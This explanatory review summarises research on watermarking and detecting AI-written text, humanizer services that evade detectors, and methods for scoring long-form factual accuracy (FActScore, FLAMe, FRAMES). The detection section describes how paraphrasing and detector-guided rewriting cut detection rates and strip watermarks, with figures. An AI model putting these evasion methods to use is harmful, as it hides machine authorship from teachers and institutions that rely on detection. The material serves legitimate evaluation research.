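Most watermarks change the probabilities from which a model picks its next word, so only the model's owner can apply them. Providers are reluctant to share those probabilities because they fear distillation, the copying problem Krishna had studied earlier. In *PostMark*, Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a watermark that a third party can add to finished text.

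PostMark converts the text into a vector and uses the vector to look up a list of words in a secret table. By default, the number of words in the list is 12% of the text's length. A language model then rewrites the text to include them. To check a text later, the detector generates a new list from it and counts how many of the listed words, or close synonyms, appear in the text. Paraphrasing changes the overall meaning only a little, so the new list should be similar to the original.

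PostMark detected 99.4% of watermarked GPT-4 texts before paraphrasing and 59.4% afterwards, at a 1% false positive rate. Detection by the only other method that works without access to the model's probabilities fell to 1.4% after paraphrasing. Two annotators who knew that some texts contained added words found only 3% of those words. Adding more words makes the watermark harder to remove by paraphrasing but makes the writing worse. When the added words equalled 30% of the text's length, detection after paraphrasing reached 98%, but the share of comparisons in which an automatic rater scored the watermarked text at least as highly as the original fell from 64% to 55%. The watermark also made biographies slightly less accurate.

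Chang and colleagues also found that the green-and-red watermark is harder to detect in text from instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. These models have fewer plausible choices for each next word, which leaves less room for a hidden pattern. After paraphrasing, the watermark was still detectable in 74.8% of Wikipedia-style texts from the basic version of Llama 3, but in only 21.6% from the instruction-tuned version. The strong watermark results from 2023 may therefore not hold for chatbots, which are instruction-tuned, because Krishna's team had tested only GPT2-XL and OPT-13B, which are not. PostMark was detectable in more of the tuned Llama's paraphrased texts, at 46.4%. But someone still has to add it before the user receives the text, and a user who plans to hide the source has no reason to ask for it.

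### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

A market has since grown for "humanizers", services that reword AI-written text to get it past detectors. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) trace this market to Krishna's 2023 paper. They offer no evidence beyond the order of events, and students' use of ChatGPT would probably have created the demand anyway. Krishna's team wrote that they meant to warn people about weak detectors, not to show students how to evade them, and they released DIPPER so that others could test detectors against it.

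Researchers did use it that way. Some newer detectors, however, are much better at detecting text that has simply been paraphrased. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) found that simple rewording made text easier for two of them, RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar effect when a small language model lightly rewrote ChatGPT's answers. This is probably because a paraphraser is itself a language model and leaves its own traces.

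A retest of DIPPER in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) shows how much this conclusion depends on the measure. The study ran nine detectors on original and paraphrased text. For Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two related language models, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 after paraphrasing, an apparent improvement. But at a 1% false positive rate, the share of texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%. AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, yet all nine caught less at the fixed rate. These results support the earlier recommendation by Krishna's team to judge detectors at a low, fixed false positive rate for this kind of use.

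Commercial humanizers do more damage than DIPPER, except to detectors whose makers have prepared for them:

| Study | Conditions | Results on reworded AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues, January 2025 | Student essays, several humanizers, 5% false positive rate | GPTZero caught 60%, Binoculars 28%, the authors' own detector 98% |
| Jabarian and Imas, August 2025 | Six genres, one humanizer, thresholds fitted to the test texts | Pangram caught nearly all longer texts; GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres |
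| Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025 | 201 texts, one humanizer | Binoculars' F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.55 |
| Wang and colleagues, November 2026 | Government texts, one open-weight humanizer, 5% false positive rate | Four established detectors caught 5–20%, a newer general-purpose model 57% |

Masrour, Emi and Spero work for Pangram, which sells the detector that did best in their study. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is stronger evidence because it is independent. It supports Pangram's claim, but only for one humanizer. In *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, Shportko and Verbitsky (2025) report F1, which combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. They describe a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, as almost unaffected, although its F1 score fell by 0.10.

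The strongest published attack uses one detector's scores to guide the rewriting. Cheng and colleagues found that this cut detection by 88% on average across eight detectors, including some not used for guidance. Krishna's team had set aside attacks that need access to a detector because they considered such access a strong assumption. The new result weakens that argument, because access to any good detector may be enough. However, when Masrour's team trained a humanizer specifically to beat their own detector, the detector still caught 93% of the humanizer's output at the normal setting.

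Humanizers can also make their users' text less accurate. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked 11 commercial humanizers and found that each changed or dropped a number, name or quoted phrase in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were to quoted phrases, but 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. Such errors barely lower standard similarity scores. Krishna's claim that DIPPER preserves meaning rested largely on such a score, so the small human evaluation is better evidence for it.

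False accusations remain a problem because a 1% false positive rate applies only to text like the samples used to set the threshold. Shill and Nandi used software to translate human-written documents into another language and back, and found that RADAR flagged 37% of them. At that rate, 370 honest students in the essay example would be flagged instead of 10.

None of these later comparisons tested retrieval, and it is unclear whether any provider runs it as a detection service. Google, where Krishna now works, has released a text watermark called SynthID. In Masrour and colleagues' test on short answers from a small Google model, rewording with DIPPER cut SynthID's detection rate from 66.5% to 1.5% at a 1% false positive rate.

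## Measuring whether long generated text is accurate

Krishna's work on evaluation began with long-form question answering, in which a model searches for relevant documents and then writes a paragraph or more in reply. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped a public leaderboard without using the documents it retrieved, then showed why its score meant little. In later papers, Krishna looked for better measures, mostly by checking a text one small piece at a time.

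### A leaderboard that rewarded the wrong thing

The questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of things like how jellyfish function without brains. The system found seven passages in Wikipedia and passed them to a model that wrote the answer. The leaderboard compared the system's answers with those of Reddit users using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

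To test whether the system used its passages, the researchers replaced them with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers preferred the answers based on relevant passages 40% of the time and those based on random ones 33%, and called the rest ties. When the researchers let the model vary its wording more, the answers based on random passages came out slightly ahead.

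One possible reason was that the system had already seen the questions. The researchers took 300 validation questions, which are supposed to be new to the system, retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each, and had three crowdworkers compare them. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. The true share could be higher because the workers saw only seven candidates per question. However, the workers' agreement with one another was only fair.

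The overlap is better established than its effect. The system scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on the others, the opposite of what memorized answers would predict. But there were only 53 questions in the second group, and ROUGE-L turned out to be a poor judge of answers anyway:

| Answer submitted | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 16.1 |
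| A random answer from the training set | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest answer by a Reddit user | 21.2 |
| The new system | 24.4 |

Copying the question scored higher than two real systems, and the new system scored higher than human-written answers. Yet volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time. These judgments were also hard to make, since most of the volunteers were computer science students who often didn't know the subject. They needed about two minutes for each pair.

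Krishna and colleagues recommended that other researchers run the same test with random documents, keep duplicate questions out of the validation set and try scoring answers sentence by sentence. Later that year, *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues, 2021) proposed fixes for all three problems.

### Judging a summary clause by clause

Human evaluation can assess long texts better than ROUGE-L, but few researchers used it. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% included no human evaluation of them. Of the 44 papers that did include it, only two released the raw judgments and only 12 reported how well the judges agreed. Most asked for a single judgment of the whole summary.

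The team compared that practice with a finer one on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Judges assessed faithfulness, meaning whether the source states or clearly implies everything in the summary. In the finer method, they marked each clause as faithful or not, and the share of faithful clauses became the summary's score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between judges fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. The drop for the articles was smaller, from 11.7 to 9.3, when the team stopped the models from copying long phrases out of them.

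Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order, so the finer one mainly gives more certainty from the same number of summaries. Part of that gain comes from averaging many yes-or-no judgments, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The comparison with the largest drop is also the least controlled, because the whole-summary ratings for the stories came from an earlier study with different judges.

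Judging every clause is expensive, so the team tested what happens when each judge gets only a random half. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, though the abstract gives only the higher figure. Disagreement between judges rose by 30–40%, and for the articles, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer was less consistent than rating the whole summary at once. Judging half the clauses is sensible for comparing systems that make many errors, but less suitable for a nearly perfect summary, because a judge has an even chance of missing its one mistake.

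A third idea, highlighting the source sentences that seemed to match each clause, did not help much. Judges were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them. The highlights saved time only on the first few clauses, and most judges said they had to read the whole source anyway.

### Counting supported facts

Unlike a summary, a chatbot's answer often has no source to check it against. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) therefore had the evaluator choose a source. They also divided the text even more finely, into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. Sentences were too coarse because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

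FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

The measure is factual precision, the share of a text's factual claims that a trusted source supports. A model's score is the average over its texts, excluding prompts it declined to answer.

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Anna Lind was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1884. She studied at Lund, described 40 species of moss and wrote a field guide. In 1931 she won the Berg Medal, a prize for botanists. She died in Oslo." An evaluator with her encyclopedia article might label it as follows:

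| Atomic fact | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lind was Swedish | Supported | |
| Lind was a botanist | Supported | |
| Lind was born in Uppsala | Supported | |
| Lind was born in 1884 | Supported | |
| Lind studied at Lund | Not supported | The article names another university |
| Lind described 40 species of moss | Not supported | The article gives no number |
| Lind wrote a field guide | Supported | |
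| Lind won the Berg Medal in 1931 | Not supported | The article mentions no medal |
| The Berg Medal is a prize for botanists | Irrelevant | It matters only if she won it |
| Lind died in Oslo | Supported | |

The source supports six of the ten facts, so the score is 60%. The irrelevant fact stays in the total and counts against the model, as it does in the published scores.

For the human study, freelance fact-checkers compared generated biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. All three models made more errors later in a biography. Perplexity's citations did not indicate accuracy, because they appeared on 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

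In the automatic version, one model splits the text into claims, and another judges whether each claim is true using passages retrieved from the person's Wikipedia page. Of the two best versions, one used ChatGPT as the checker, and the other combined a smaller LLaMA model with a test of how well the claim's wording fit Wikipedia's text.

| FActScore, % | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
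| Human fact-checkers | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA with the extra test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT as checker | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

The error of less than 2% reported in the abstract requires using the LLaMA version for the first two models and the ChatGPT version for the third. Someone testing a new model wouldn't know which version to choose, and the wrong choice here produced errors of up to 9.9 points. Both versions still ranked the three models correctly, and Min and colleagues advise running both.

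The total can also be accurate when individual judgments are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. ChatGPT was better at judging single facts, but its mistakes were mostly false claims judged as supported, so they cancelled out less. The automatic score is therefore safer for ranking models than for identifying which sentences to distrust.

The team used it on 6,500 biographies written by 12 models and by people. Checking them by hand would have cost $26,000. The biographies written by people scored higher than those by any model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT wrote 37.

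### What the percentage leaves out

The score's main weakness is that it ignores omissions. The model could have scored 100% on Anna Lind by stopping after the first four facts. Min and colleagues acknowledged this, and recommended reporting the score with the number of facts and the share of prompts a model declines to answer.

Other researchers have added a measure of coverage. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a common version, in which K is the number of supported facts that earns full marks:

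Recall@K = the smaller of 1 and (supported facts / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × Recall@K / (precision + Recall@K)

The choice of K can decide which text wins:

| Biography of Lind | Precision | F1@K if K = 6 | F1@K if K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| First four facts only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines evaluations that set K to the median number of claims among the models being compared. Changing which models were included shifted F1@K by more than 0.1, even though the responses being scored stayed the same.

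*Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how many of them the answer covers, giving more weight to the important ones. The weighting also addresses FActScore's assumption that all facts matter equally, which Min's team took from *LongEval*. Under that assumption, a wrong birthplace lowers a biography's score as much as an invented criminal conviction. But *LongEval* had already explained that it didn't use weights because importance varies between subjects and between readers, so any weighting builds in someone's view of what matters.

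Weighting all claims equally also rewards padding. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating that Biden is a human. Ten more statements that Lind was a botanist would raise her biography's score from 60% to 80%. To prevent this, *Core* counts only claims that are informative and not repeated.

Checking each fact separately can also miss errors in how the facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends two men named Dick Hanley, one involved in American football and the other a swimmer, as if they were one person. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact for one man or the other.

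Accuracy scores also depend on the source used to check the facts. Min's team took 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported facts about little-known people and found that three were true according to other web pages. Their definition allows for this because it measures support from a named source, not truth in general, so scores based on different sources aren't comparable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rechecking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that produce long responses, and changed their ranking.

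How empty answers are scored can matter even more. In the same comparison, one method's precision on general questions rose from 0.101 to 0.781 when responses with no claims were excluded instead of scored as zero. FActScore also excludes refusals, so a model that rarely answers can look very accurate. The 2026 paper recommends reporting claim counts and refusal rates, much as Min and colleagues did in 2023.

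Most of these critics keep the basic method of splitting a text into claims and checking them. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version. *Embedding Trust* (2025) criticizes FActScore for needing several model calls for each text and scaling badly with length. It proposes Segment-Score, which uses newer models that can read more text at once and return structured results.

### Training models to grade other models

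In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) built FLAMe, a family of automatic raters that can judge factual precision as well as other qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and the correctness of code. They gathered 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research, including the FActScore study, and turned them into 102 tasks. Each example contains instructions, a text to judge and the human verdict. They then fine-tuned Google's 24-billion-parameter PaLM 2 model to give the same verdicts.

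They left out judgments by other models, partly because these can pass on errors and partly because some companies' terms forbid using their models' output to build competitors. The current disputes over distillation involve this kind of restriction.

In July 2024 the best version of FLAMe scored 87.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two responses. GPT-4 scored 85.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 88.1% and a specialized Nvidia model 92.2%. Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe beat all the general-purpose models they tested on 8 of 12 benchmarks. That count uses the highest-scoring of three FLAMe versions on each benchmark, and no single version won more than six outright.

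One benchmark tested whether models could tell if a paraphrase kept the original meaning, using human ratings of DIPPER's paraphrases from Krishna's detection research. FLAMe scored 48.3, the same as PaLM 2, the model it was built from, had scored before the extra training on millions of human judgments. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.6.

FLAMe was less biased than GPT-4 overall, scoring 0.13 against 0.31 (lower is better). It was much less affected by the order of the responses or by the names of the models that wrote them. But a statement that most people preferred one response influenced FLAMe (0.18) and not GPT-4 (0.00), although the authors say FLAMe matched or beat GPT-4 on all six kinds of bias.

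Like *RankGen*, FLAMe could also choose among a model's candidate outputs. Using FLAMe to pick from ten programs raised one coding model's success rate from 21.2% to 31.1%.

FLAMe's main limitation for long text is that the team trained it on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. The biomedical articles in *LongEval* averaged about 3,000 words, so a typical one would exceed that limit even without the summary being checked. GPT-4 also judged long answers to questions better than FLAMe, scoring 77.0 to 74.2.

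### Questions that need several documents

In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) returned to systems that search before they answer. The lead author, Satyapriya Krishna of Harvard, did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind, hosted by Kalpesh Krishna and Anhad Mohananey. The paper's test, FRAMES, avoids much of the difficulty of grading long answers by using questions with short, definite answers. One question is who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won for best actor.

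The team first had a language model write the questions, but more than 30% of the results contained invented material. People then wrote 824 questions, each of which needs between 2 and 15 Wikipedia articles. The team excluded yes-or-no questions because a model could guess the answers. Three months later, they checked the questions again and removed the 5.5% of samples whose answers were no longer true. The automatic rater that marks the responses agreed with human markers 96% of the time.

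| What Gemini 1.5 Pro had to work with | % correct |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 40.8 |
| Four articles from one keyword search | 47.4 |
| Articles from five rounds of searching | 66 |
| Every article the question's author used | 72.9 |

This design shows whether documents affect the answers, which the ELI5 leaderboard could not. It also separates failures of search from failures of reasoning. Even when given every article, the model got 27% of the questions wrong, and about 80% of those errors involved arithmetic, tables or a final step such as converting a year into Roman numerals. Reaching 66% took five queries in each round and ten articles per query, or up to 250 articles for one question. The team also warns that some of the information may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

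DeepSeek tested two of its best-known models on FRAMES. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores of 73.3% for V3 and 80.5% for GPT-4o, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 82.5% for R1. DeepSeek treated FRAMES as a test of reading long inputs, and R1 could not use a search engine, so the closest comparison is with Gemini's 72.9% when given every article, rather than its 40.8% or 66%.

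Even among reading tests, results depend on the set-up. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) reports 79.6% for R1, about three points below DeepSeek's own figure, and 70.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since scored higher than all of these. Since DeepSeek's figure for R1 was already above 80% in January 2025, the reading version is probably of little use for distinguishing between current models.

Others use FRAMES as its creators intended, to test searching. *Open Deep Search* (2025) shows an agent answering a question about the song that Kanye West sampled in "Power". The agent identifies the band as King Crimson, searches again for the singer's year of birth, and answers correctly. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) lists FRAMES among the common tests for agents that search the web and write long, cited reports. But a correct short answer on FRAMES doesn't show that such a report is accurate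 throughout, so the report's claims still need to be checked.
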